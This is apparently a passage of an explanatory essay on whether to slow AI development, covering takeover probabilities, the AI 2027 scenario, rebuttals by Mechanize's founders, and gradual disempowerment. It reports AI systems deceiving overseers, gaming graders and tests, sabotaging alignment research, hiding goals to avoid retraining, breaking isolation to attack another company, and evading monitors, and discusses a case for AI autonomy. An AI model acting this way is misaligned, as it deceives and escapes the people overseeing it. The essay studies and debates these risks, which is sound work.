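Outsiders can't check any of this directly. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company kept releasing new models in September and November. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

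### Weeks, years or a decade?

A six-week stop in pretraining delays AI by much less than six weeks, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's stop will delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Plan A aims for a delay more than a thousand times as long. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing them with the few months that separate Anthropic from its rivals.

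Waiting periods would delay automation more, because they apply again to each new model. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping up such a wait throughout an intelligence explosion would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that makes leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's model, that would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these figures are very uncertain.

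Both men want much more time than this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous AI from them. Studying their alignment, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn far more about what can go wrong from current models, so he now thinks extra time would be useful.

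Lifland thinks many years are necessary. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would want American companies to resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

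So far, the pauses in training have lasted days or weeks, and each has covered only part of one company's work. Mechanize's founders can fairly say that nobody has given anything up and that competition quickly leads companies to resume work. But their argument doesn't show that longer delays are impossible, and company leaders have begun to ask for limits on the whole industry. Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). After Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, UA.News reports.

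Limits on the whole industry would probably need government support, and President Trump has resisted the idea. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. Days later he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside audits, but it doesn't commit them to slow down. His refusal makes a long American slowdown unlikely for now, but it is a political choice that he or a later president could reverse.

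## How likely is a violent AI takeover, and would delay make it less likely?

Slowing AI is useful here only if it lowers the risk of a takeover, though people who fear one often treat a high risk as reason enough to slow down. If the chance of a violent takeover were 60% with or without ten extra years of preparation, the extra years would only postpone the danger. A one-year delay that cut the chance from 5% to 1%, however, might be well worth having.

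The scenario authors think the risk of a violent AI takeover is high and that extra time could greatly reduce it. By contrast, Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, considers the chance of AI directly causing human extinction "very low" and doubts that delay would meaningfully lower it.

### What the probabilities mean

Kokotajlo said in July 2026, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that AI systems would more likely than not turn on humans under current conditions. He also told the podcast The Diary of a CEO that things had a 70% chance of going horribly wrong. Hamamoto (2026), in *Don't misread what the 70% means*, points out that this is not a 70% chance of extinction. The figure presumably includes other disasters Kokotajlo worries about, such as a permanent dictatorship, so it isn't the probability of an AI takeover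 either.

Lifland has given a lower figure of about 35–40% for "p(doom)", informal shorthand for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. He doesn't hold it with much confidence, and said in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well.

Other people's estimates range from almost zero to almost 100%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 10–25% from Amodei and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton added that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". A reader of Barnett's essay put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million.

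The scenario authors have detailed models of when AI will automate coding and how fast it will improve afterwards, but nothing comparable for alignment. Lifland told AXRP that the AI in *AI 2027* is misaligned probably because most of the team already expected misalignment. He has since tried a very simple model in which the chance of success depends on how much computing power a company devotes to alignment and how well its leaders make decisions. He thinks it still lacks the hard part, a way to work out what goals a given training process will produce.

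Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% under Plan A and the chance of takeover above 50% on the current path. These estimates imply that the plan would cut the risk by at least 35 percentage points. Delay alone wouldn't account for all of this reduction, because Plan A also opens up research and spreads AI across many companies. American and Chinese governments capable of agreeing to Plan A and enforcing it would also probably have handled AI better than average without it.

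### How training could produce a hostile system

*AI 2027* explains the risk of a violent AI takeover through a fictional company called OpenBrain. Manuel, a forum user, reposted part of the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum.

In the story, OpenBrain first trains a model to predict text, and then successfully trains it to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Problems start when the company trains the model by rewarding it for completing long, difficult tasks. A grader can check whether a program runs, but often can't tell an honest report from one that only looks honest. Both reports earn the same reward, so training favours apparent success.

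The model then acquires goals that nobody intended. Its idea of honesty narrows, so that a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie. Gathering information, acquiring resources and impressing people help with almost any task, and at first the model does these things to be a better assistant. But reasoning from that goal every time uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes the reasoning and leaves the habits. The model now pursues information and influence for their own sake.

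OpenBrain catches its model Agent-3 lying and trains it to be honest. The company then catches fewer lies, but it can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying.

Its successor, Agent-4, knows that its goals differ from the company's and hides this. About 300,000 copies do AI research at roughly fifty times human speed. They no longer reason in English, so people can't read their thoughts. Agent-4 could try to escape, but it might get caught, and it isn't clear what it would do if it succeeded. It stays and works on its own replacement, which it tries to align to itself instead of to the company.

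Employees find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, and one of them leaks a memo to the New York Times. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the authors thought more likely, the committee votes to continue because China is only a few months behind. AI systems spread through the company and the government and build factories full of robots. They gain much of their power lawfully, and people still formally approve decisions but have little real power. The systems wait until they can survive without people, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone.

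*AI 2027* doesn't claim that events would certainly go this way. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. AI Futures Project's *AI Goals Forecast* sets out several alternatives: an AI might follow its written rules, do what its developers meant, follow a distorted version of either, or pursue reward. *AI 2027* also concedes that if AI systems still reason mostly in readable English when they automate AI research, people will notice misalignment much more easily.

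Estimates of the chance of a takeover vary so much partly because moderate disagreements about each step can multiply into a very large disagreement about the result. Suppose a takeover requires four things: training gives an AI system dangerous goals, the system hides them, its developers fail to catch it, and it gains enough power to win. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets a 41% chance of takeover. At 50% per step the result is about 6%, and at 20% it is less than 0.2%.

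### The founders' answer

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) respond to a different version of the argument. They criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because they think it comes closest to a standard case for AI doom. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The scenario authors are less certain, so refuting the book could still leave a risk large enough to justify a slowdown. Some of the objections to the book also apply to the scenario authors' argument.

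#### Evolution and training

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, yet humans ended up loving ice cream, which would have been hard to predict. They argue that, likewise, nobody can predict what an AI will want once it has power, whatever its developers trained it to do.

The founders reply that evolution is a much cruder process. It can only change the genome, which contains very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. *Gradient descent*, the standard method of training AI, directly adjusts all the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The founders think it is more like a person learning. If everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably grow up to think so too. They conclude that "you do get what you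 train for".

In a line-by-line reply to the essay, S.K. objects that this fails for extramarital sex, since many people raised in cultures that condemned affairs have had them anyway. Upbringing may shape what people say they believe more reliably than what they do when tempted, and an AI's actions are what matter here.

The founders are right that gradient descent gives developers much finer control than evolution has, which is a good answer to the claim that an AI's goals will be almost random. But the scenario doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution. OpenBrain's graders reward reports that only look honest, and finer control would make the model even better at producing them. Developers also have to be able to recognise the behaviour they want to train for.

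Some evidence on chatbots that encourage users' delusions fits this view. S.K. cites an August 2025 investigation in which Kimi K2, a Chinese model, encouraged delusions least often. Its developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on criticism of its own work, not on flattering people. This supports the founders' claim that behaviour follows training and suggests that other companies had been rewarding the wrong behaviour.

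#### Are the known failures human?

Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed in tests. In a hypothetical scenario, several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated at coding, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update, and some chatbots drove users to delusion or suicide.

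The founders answer that these failures are recognisably human, since people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a real person. They add that the failures are rare, and that most chatbots, like most people, aren't wildly antisemitic. Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, but the founders argue that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should also accept superintelligent AI with similar morals.

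S.K. points to behaviour that looks less human, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which led it to ask users to post about them online. His better reply accepts the founders' description and argues that if AI systems have human drives, aligning them may be as hard as stopping a country from turning to Nazism and committing genocide. He also thinks a superintelligent human would be less dangerous than a superintelligent AI. One such person couldn't kill everyone and rebuild civilisation alone, and a group would have to agree on a plan and communicate in ways that others could understand. Copies of one AI might agree and communicate far more easily.

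Whether an AI's drives are human or alien therefore matters less than the founders suggest. AI 2027 compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who wants profit and puts up with regulations only because he has to. That is a familiar human motive, and most such executives do little harm because courts, rivals and employees limit what they can do. The danger in the scenario comes from a system that has escaped those limits.

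Even rare failures are worrying when companies run so many agents. Anthropic's monitor blocked a tiny share of its agents' decisions in August, but that came to more than 21,000. Most were presumably minor, but if a failure could be catastrophic, the number of attempts matters as well as the rate.

#### Can evidence count against the argument?

The founders mainly object that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Millions of people use AI every day, and hardly anyone catches it planning to kill people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies trained these systems to sound friendly, so their friendliness shows little about their real goals. The founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

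They want a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, which people could test now, and don't demand that anyone produce a murderous superintelligence as proof. They say Yudkowsky and Soares failed to predict how easily companies could make language models friendly, then claimed their theory had been compatible with this all along.

Kokotajlo addressed the same charge in a forum exchange about predictions of doom. His opponent argued that someone who predicts an asteroid strike should be able to say where in the sky to look for the asteroid. Likewise, the opponent argued, a theory of intelligence good enough to make doom 99% certain should also predict something surprising before doom occurs.

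Kokotajlo answered that a prediction is only falsifiable relative to a rival prediction. For example, three people might disagree about a dog sitting in a burning room. The first says the fire will grow and kill the dog, the second says the fire will go out, and the third says the fire will grow but the dog will survive. If the fire grows, the second person is proved wrong, but no evidence can separate the first view from the third until the dog's fate is known. Until then, each of those two views is as unfalsifiable as the other, so people have to compare the arguments in other ways, such as by examining their assumptions.

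The opponent's demand is reasonable when someone claims to be nearly certain. It is a weaker objection to someone who puts the risk at 20% because nobody understands how training shapes goals, since that estimate is based on ignorance rather than deep insight.

Kokotajlo's point about symmetry is correct, but the two sides have different kinds of support. The founders can cite a long record of technologies that people made safe, and AI models that have become more obedient with each version. The scenario authors can answer that this record might mislead, because a capable system could hide its faults. The cookie comparison doesn't address this, because training selects for seeming helpful, while nobody picked the colleague from millions of candidates for her skill at seeming generous.

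Another, simpler reason present systems might not attempt a takeover is that they would gain nothing from it. S.K. notes that no known AI could survive without people or seize control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios. Their good behaviour is therefore evidence about how they act when takeover is impossible, and nobody has yet seen how an AI would behave if it could succeed.

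### Is there only one chance?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before AI becomes able to defeat humanity, while failure is survivable. After that, the ideas have to work on the first try.

The founders see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but far too weak to conquer the world. AI systems will probably pass through the same middle range, able to resist control in some situations but not others, which gives people time to find and fix problems. Genetically engineering smarter humans over many generations would likewise produce many intermediate stages before anyone became powerful enough to rule the rest.

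Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow progress wouldn't prevent a takeover either. They compare AI systems to young dragons that people have enslaved. However slowly the dragons grow, one day they will all look at each other, nod, and burn their owners. The founders reply that nobody knows whether raising dragons slowly would make them safer, because dragons don't exist. They say there is some evidence about AI, because models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

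The founders are probably right that there will be a middle stage, but it will help only if people can see the failures that matter and have enough time to correct them.

As S.K. points out, the scenario has a middle stage, but OpenBrain wastes it. The company builds one model after another and patches the faults it finds, but misses the misalignment in Agent-3. Microsoft is easier to watch because its thousands of employees can read its plans, resign or talk to the police.

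Suppose it takes three months to find a serious fault, understand it, fix it and test the fix. Developers can do this sixteen times if AI spends four years in the middle range, but only twice if an intelligence explosion takes it through that range in six months. Two chances is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture, in which developers get one, than to the founders'. The founders' argument therefore depends on their forecast that AI research won't get far ahead of the economy.

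### Learning from failure

Barnett's case against delay also rests on the history of technology. He argues that planes, cars, electrical systems, lifts and anaesthesia became safe mainly because people used them widely, discovered what went wrong under real conditions and built better versions. Laboratory experiments contributed less, and people did not make these technologies safe by halting development to think hard about the dangers. He thinks a halt to AI development would mostly interrupt this process of learning from use.

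This is a good argument against trying to solve every problem on paper. But people could make flying safe by learning from crashes because each crash left almost everyone in the world alive. Investigators studied the wreckage, and engineers repaired the other planes. A successful AI takeover would leave nobody able to do either. An AI, unlike a plane, might also behave better during an inspection than in use.

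Kokotajlo argues that developers can't simply fix problems as they arise, mainly because some failures become obvious only after it's too late. An AI that understands its situation might realise that it is misaligned and conceal this until it no longer needs to. Developers can learn a lot from the failures they see, but that sample is biased because it leaves out the best-hidden ones.

Even visible failures take time to correct. A reader called titotal, replying to Barnett, agreed that people learn to adapt as a technology spreads but said that adapting is harder when change is very fast. If safety comes from experience, a slower pace gives people more experience with each generation of AI before the next arrives. The history Barnett cites supports wide use more clearly than it supports speed.

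It also includes deliberate delays. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators around the world grounded the plane in 2019, and American regulators kept it grounded for 20 months. People still learned from using the plane, but they stopped flying it while they worked out the lessons of the crashes.

Barnett's argument is a stronger objection to a complete halt than to Plan A. He thinks technologies become safer as developers build improved versions, which a complete halt would prevent. Plan A lets companies keep serving customers during its first pause and then resume improving their models under a rising limit. People would still find faults through ordinary use, and would have years instead of months to correct them.

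Another reader suggested speeding up narrow scientific tools such as AlphaFold while slowing down language models, which seem to cause most of the problems. Barnett rejected this in March 2026. He expects general-purpose agents to do far more for human health, because medical progress also needs factories, supply chains and hospitals. More medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced widespread MRI scanners, he wrote, because the scanners needed large liquid helium plants. He added that the usefulness of general agents "is precisely what makes them risky". If he is right, switching to a different kind of AI can't avoid the dangers and still keep most of the benefits, so it matters more whether delay would reduce the dangers.

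### How much would extra time help?

Kokotajlo thinks a delay of a few months would probably achieve little. Developers may need to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes start again with a different design. Each change could make earlier safety work obsolete. Safe systems may also take longer to build, just as a safe car costs more because it needs seat belts and airbags.

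He isn't sure that even a decade would be enough, and he thinks it probably wouldn't be if only humans did the research. He hopes people could first build AI researchers that are about as capable as the best humans and honest, though not guaranteed to be honest in every situation. Until then, independently trained AI systems would monitor one another, and teams of testers would keep trying to defeat the safeguards. Vast numbers of the honest AI researchers, thinking perhaps a hundred times faster than people, could then work out within a few years how to make superintelligence safe.

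This plan relies on AI researchers that may be secretly misaligned, as the AI in the scenario is. If they are, employing a billion of them makes matters worse. Delay therefore has to help early, by giving people time to check the first AI researchers before trusting them with the rest of the work. Limiting them to human level should help, because people have a better chance of understanding their work and of containing them if something goes wrong.

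The value of a delay depends heavily on its length. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment needs only a few months of extra work, a 40% chance that it needs between one and ten years, and a 30% chance that even ten years wouldn't be enough. A six-week pause would make little difference, a delay of a few months could succeed in 30% of cases, and a ten-year slowdown could succeed in up to 70%. Someone who thinks alignment is almost solved, as Barnett seems to, would put nearly all the probability on the first case and see little benefit in waiting. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible would see little benefit even in a ten-year slowdown. A long but temporary slowdown makes most sense to people between these extremes.

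In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gains a few months, switches to a safer kind of AI and succeeds in aligning it, but can't be confident that it has. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a good ending in which alignment took longer, but couldn't find one with believable international politics. Their later attempt, Plan A, assumes that both governments want a deal.

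### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have good evidence for the first step in the scenario authors' story, in which training rewards apparent success. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to appear successful across many kinds of task, sometimes at the expense of other aims. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, is on the scenario authors' side and also worked on Plan A, but he attributes most of this behaviour to a jumble of motives that did well in training rather than to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage. His account suggests that current systems resemble the early, sloppy Agent-3 more than the scheming Agent-4.

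Incompetence may also explain some of the behaviour. A model that can't tell whether it has finished a job will sometimes claim success by mistake, and better models should do this less. Incompetence would be a weaker explanation if more capable models still overstated their work, especially when a checker was unlikely to notice.

There is less evidence about concealment. *AI 2027* mentions an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system for higher scores. Researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. This shows that models can knowingly cheat and that readable reasoning can expose the cheating.

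In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether training models to reason about written rules against deception before acting would make them deceive less. They looked for *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. In new kinds of test, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% of the time afterwards.

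That is a large improvement, and the kind of progress the founders expect. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this made them behave better, so part of the improvement may have come from models noticing the tests more often. The study shows that models will sometimes deceive people and that training can make them do it less in tests. It doesn't show that they have secret long-term goals, or that the training would remove any such goals.

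The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face took place outside a laboratory exercise. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour (August 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. In July, Kokotajlo described the attack as a search for the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. On either account, they broke into another company to do well on the test.

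The attack shows that large numbers of AI agents can work together across boundaries their developers set, without anyone asking them to. It is much weaker evidence of hidden goals. The agents pursued success on a task and ignored the limits on how to achieve it. They weren't gathering power for some distant purpose, as far as METR could tell, and they had no evident wish to harm people. Kokotajlo considers the attack important because it combined several kinds of behaviour in one real event, where researchers had already seen each kind separately. He expects systems with longer-term goals to fail in far more ambitious ways.

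The founders could reasonably describe the same attack as a survivable failure that people noticed and learned from, since OpenAI paused some training and strengthened its controls. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. But OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A week's delay did limited damage in 2026, but in the scenario Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress on algorithms every week.

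OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research later found ways agents could have evaded OpenAI's monitoring. The lack of observed plots is therefore less reassuring, because the monitors could have missed some, though these findings aren't evidence that a misaligned system tried to hide.

Claude also does far more of the research on its successors than it did when the founders wrote their essay. This may help with alignment, since AI systems can run far more experiments than human researchers can. It also makes it easier to imagine AI companies working as the third step of the scenario describes, although that step still requires a system with hidden goals, and nobody has found one.

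This evidence makes it hard to argue that misalignment is only a theoretical worry, though the founders never quite argued that. Their essay named flattery and cheating for reward as the most plausible future risks because existing systems already did both. The Hugging Face attack looks like a large-scale case of cheating for reward. Both sides could have forecast frequent, visible and occasionally serious failures, and the evidence fits that forecast. It doesn't yet show whether more capable systems will hide their failures.

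Barnett's essay and his comment in March came before the July attack, so they don't respond to it. Erdil has since changed his mind about how fast AI might improve. By November he took the chance of an intelligence explosion seriously enough to agree that the world needs a plan for one. He wasn't discussing what training does to an AI's goals, but the founders' answer to the "one chance" argument relies on AI improving slowly enough for people to correct mistakes, and Erdil now sees a real chance that it won't.

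## Would a peaceful transfer of power to AI systems be a loss?

AI systems could come to run most companies and governments without using force, as people hand them more of the work. Barnett thinks this would probably be good, or at least morally neutral. Anyone who considers it a loss has a reason to slow AI down even if AI never turns violent.

### The transfer that Barnett hopes for

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, published in January 2025, Barnett distinguishes two ways people could lose power. In *violent disempowerment*, AI systems take control by force, which he considers bad. In *peaceful disempowerment*, humanity's share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks, eventually to a very low level, while people and AIs keep living together and trading.

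He expects AIs to gain legal rights step by step. They would own themselves, take paid jobs, sign contracts and buy property with their earnings. Companies and public bodies would hire them for increasingly important posts because they would do most work better than people.

Barnett compares humanity to the landowning aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Within a century or two the aristocrats lost their dominance, but many became richer, because industry created new wealth instead of taking theirs. The comparison is less encouraging in France and Russia, where revolutionaries killed or dispossessed many aristocrats. And aristocrats who survived could join the new industrial class, whereas people may be unable to compete with AI at all unless they merge with it, as Barnett suggests some might.

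Barnett's definition of "peaceful" excludes any transfer in which AIs steal people's wealth, make the planet uninhabitable or turn hostile later. That makes his claim easier to accept but harder to act on, because people would have to hand over power before they knew how the AIs would use it. The takeover in *AI 2027* looks much like the handover he hopes for until the AIs turn on people.

### Would legal rights keep AI peaceful?

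Barnett also has a practical argument for AI rights. In an earlier essay, *Consider granting AIs freedom*, he supposes that the first AIs with goals of their own will be too weak to take over the world. They will have good reason to hide those goals or escape if their owners can delete or retrain them at any time. Owning property would give them a lawful way to pursue their goals, since even an AI that cared only about paperclips could take a job and buy some. It would also give them something to lose by breaking the law.

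He draws on an idea that Salib and Goldstein (2026) have since published in a law review as *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They would give AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. Without these rights, they argue, people and AIs would each do best by permanently disabling the other, even if that meant heavy losses. The rights would let both sides make many small trades, and the prospect of more would give them a reason to keep the peace.

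One reader of Barnett's essay replied that this was like preventing burglary by giving burglars the money. The reader argued that whatever the law allows, some AIs will want things it forbids. Barnett answered that people also want different things and mostly cooperate, and that few goals require breaking sensible laws.

The reader then imagined an AI that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40% chance of being caught. If it lost everything when caught, it would still average 1.2 times its original wealth (60% × 2). The crime would be unprofitable only if the chance of detection exceeded 50%. Rights therefore seem most likely to keep the peace while AIs are roughly as capable as people, the case Barnett considers in his paperclip example. He would also keep some controls on AIs.

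### How would people live without wages?

Average wages have risen alongside automation for two centuries, as Barnett acknowledges in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). But earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people could move to other work. Full automation would leave very few tasks for people to move to.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to become much richer, with investments and welfare replacing their wages. Barnett has added that people could also rely on help from relatives and on jobs such as childcare, in which customers may prefer a person.

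The founders' model is Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce but only citizens can claim most benefits. Citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. The founders argue that after full automation, robots and AI would do for all of humanity what migrants do for Qatari citizens. If the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. For about 270 million adults, this would cost some $40 trillion, or around 13% of the enlarged economy. There would be enough money, but whether people could be sure of getting it is a harder question.

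The founders admit that people who own almost nothing before full automation might starve, but they consider the risk small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies". Most people live elsewhere, and a poor country with no AI companies to tax might depend on whatever richer countries chose to share.

The comparison with Qatar also fits badly with Barnett's case for AI rights. Qatar's citizens live well partly because the migrants have little claim on the country's wealth. If AIs owned their labour and kept their earnings, less of the new wealth would automatically flow to people. Governments could tax the AIs, but AIs with political influence might resist.

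Another reader doubted that AIs would earn much. Anyone could copy them in vast numbers, which would drive their wages down to the cost of running them, and most people would rather use an obedient AI than pay an independent one. People would then keep nearly all the wealth they started with. Barnett replied that AIs might earn more at first, and that regulation could keep them scarce. His reply makes it plausible that AIs could support themselves, but not that they would come to own most of the economy.

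### Losing control without a seizure of power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also need people's work, which is easy to overlook because they always have. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If wages disappear and nothing replaces them, most people lose their power as customers too, and companies will produce for whoever still has money.

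Competition makes the transfer of power to AI systems hard to stop. A company that has people check every AI decision will lose business to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. People stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. Wages might rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so workers could have little warning.

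Governments have depended on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. AI could remove both of these limits on government power. Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago, point to oil states as a warning. Qatar is a well-known example. The founders cite it for its generous pensions, but it also illustrates how little say people may have when their government doesn't need their taxes.

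Welfare could replace lost wages, but the government would then control most people's income just as it stopped needing their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "shifting the burden" for solving an economic problem by relying on a state that has less and less reason to serve people. Making each AI system obedient wouldn't solve this, because every system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence.

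*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such accounts, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could provoke strikes, bans or revolts while people still had enough leverage to win. But a government might buy off the unrest with welfare payments, which would create the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

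### Would abundance reach people who have no leverage?

This is a question of fact, although nobody can fully test it in advance. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht describes a pessimistic view that rights depend on power. On this view, workers won their rights because they could strike or revolt, and once machines do the work and the fighting, the machines' owners no longer have to respect those rights.

The founders answer with the history of welfare in developed countries, where social spending rose from less than 10% of national output in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% in the twenty-first. Much of it goes to pensioners, disabled people and parents of young children, who have little labour to withhold. The founders add that if the rich could block redistribution, they would have abolished progressive income tax long ago.

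This is good evidence that people can receive a large share of a country's income without working for it. But pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. Every government in that period also needed a large human workforce, so the record doesn't show what a government would do if it needed nobody's work.

Critics have also asked Barnett what would happen if AIs lawfully bought up farmland or water rights. The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become conscious* raises a similar danger, that AIs might eventually compete for resources and put data centres and solar panels ahead of houses and fields. It notes that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting bots run companies. Barnett agrees that mass destitution would be bad, whoever caused it, but expects so much abundance that providing for everyone would be easy.

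Abundance helps less with things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose people start with 90% of all wealth and earn 20% a year on it, while AIs start with 10% and earn 40%. After 30 years, people are about 240 times richer but own only 8% of the total. If land prices have risen in line with total wealth, people can afford less than a tenth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues would call the smaller share *relative disempowerment*. It becomes *absolute disempowerment* if people can no longer meet their basic needs. A law reserving farmland for food could prevent that, but only if people still had enough political power to pass and enforce it.

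Another objection is that AIs running complicated systems might pursue slightly wrong goals and break something that nobody can repair. Barnett's advice to extend AI freedoms gradually would help people catch faults that show up early. It would help much less once the systems became too fast and complex for people to oversee, or once nobody remembered how to run them.

Some evidence could arrive before full automation. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much they spend without supervision. If people's incomes and political influence held up as these figures rose, the founders' optimism would seem much more justified.

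### A market of AIs, or ten minds?

Barnett imagines many AIs with different aims, trading with people and each other under the law. Kokotajlo expects only about ten AI minds to make nearly all the decisions, and told 80,000 Hours that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". In that case, markets and courts would protect people much less, because copies of the same few models might be the workers, the managers and the judges.

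Plan A proposes a citizen's dividend to make up for lost wages, but this would leave people dependent on the government, just as welfare would. The dividend would be only as secure as the plan's other measures for keeping governments and companies accountable.

Plan A ends with a transfer of power to AIs, so the scenario's authors don't object to every such transfer. They want people to have good reason to trust the AIs first. Barnett would accept AIs whose goals people don't share, as long as those AIs had strong reasons to stay within the law.

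### Do Besiroglu and Erdil agree with Barnett?

They agree with him in part. When Patel interviewed them, he suggested that people might realise they were outmatched and settle for meagre concessions. Besiroglu replied that if the transfer was peaceful, it was "much less of a thing to worry about", and that people could benefit from a far larger economy.

Erdil expects AIs to eventually do most of the economy's work, and agreed that they could probably take over if they all decided to. But he pointed out that the United States could easily invade Guatemala and doesn't. AIs that grew up within existing laws would lose something by undermining them, and if they already earned nearly all the income, they would gain little by taking the rest.

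Patel answered that the East India Company also began by trading in India and ended up ruling it. Erdil agreed that the precedent was relevant but doubted that AIs would act as a group any more than young people do. Patel thought copies of one system might be able to act together much more easily. He added that the native peoples of Mexico lost power even though the Spanish conquistadors there fought one another.

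Neither founder argued in this exchange that AIs should have legal rights. *Life after work*, which they wrote with Barnett, describes AIs as "tireless servants" and doesn't mention rights for them. The moral case for AI autonomy is best attributed to Barnett rather than to the founders.

### Does human control matter in itself?

Even if abundance reached everyone, Kulveit and colleagues would still see an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources towards ends it had chosen. Erdil would be surprised if, even without AI, people much like us were still making all the important decisions in a million years. But doubt that human control would last that long is a weak reason to give it up within decades. As Patel pointed out, when change is slower, more of the people alive at the time can influence where it leads.

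Barnett thinks the interests of AIs should count too. He cares about what kind of mind a being has, not whether it is biological. People let children grow up and become powerful without requiring them to serve their parents. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people who exist only to serve, and whose owners brainwash them if they develop wishes of their own. Most people would be horrified, and he thinks the usual approach to aligning AI is uncomfortably similar.

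Barnett leans towards *preference utilitarianism*, the view that what matters morally is how far beings get what they want. On this view, an AI with rich, coherent preferences would matter morally even if it couldn't feel pleasure or pain. A reader objected that an AI might behave as though it had wishes without experiencing anything, so people could give up control for the sake of beings that nothing can benefit or harm. Barnett thinks advanced AIs may well be conscious, partly because consciousness seems widespread among animals. No accepted test could settle whether AIs are conscious, and people who agreed on that could still disagree about how much human control is worth.

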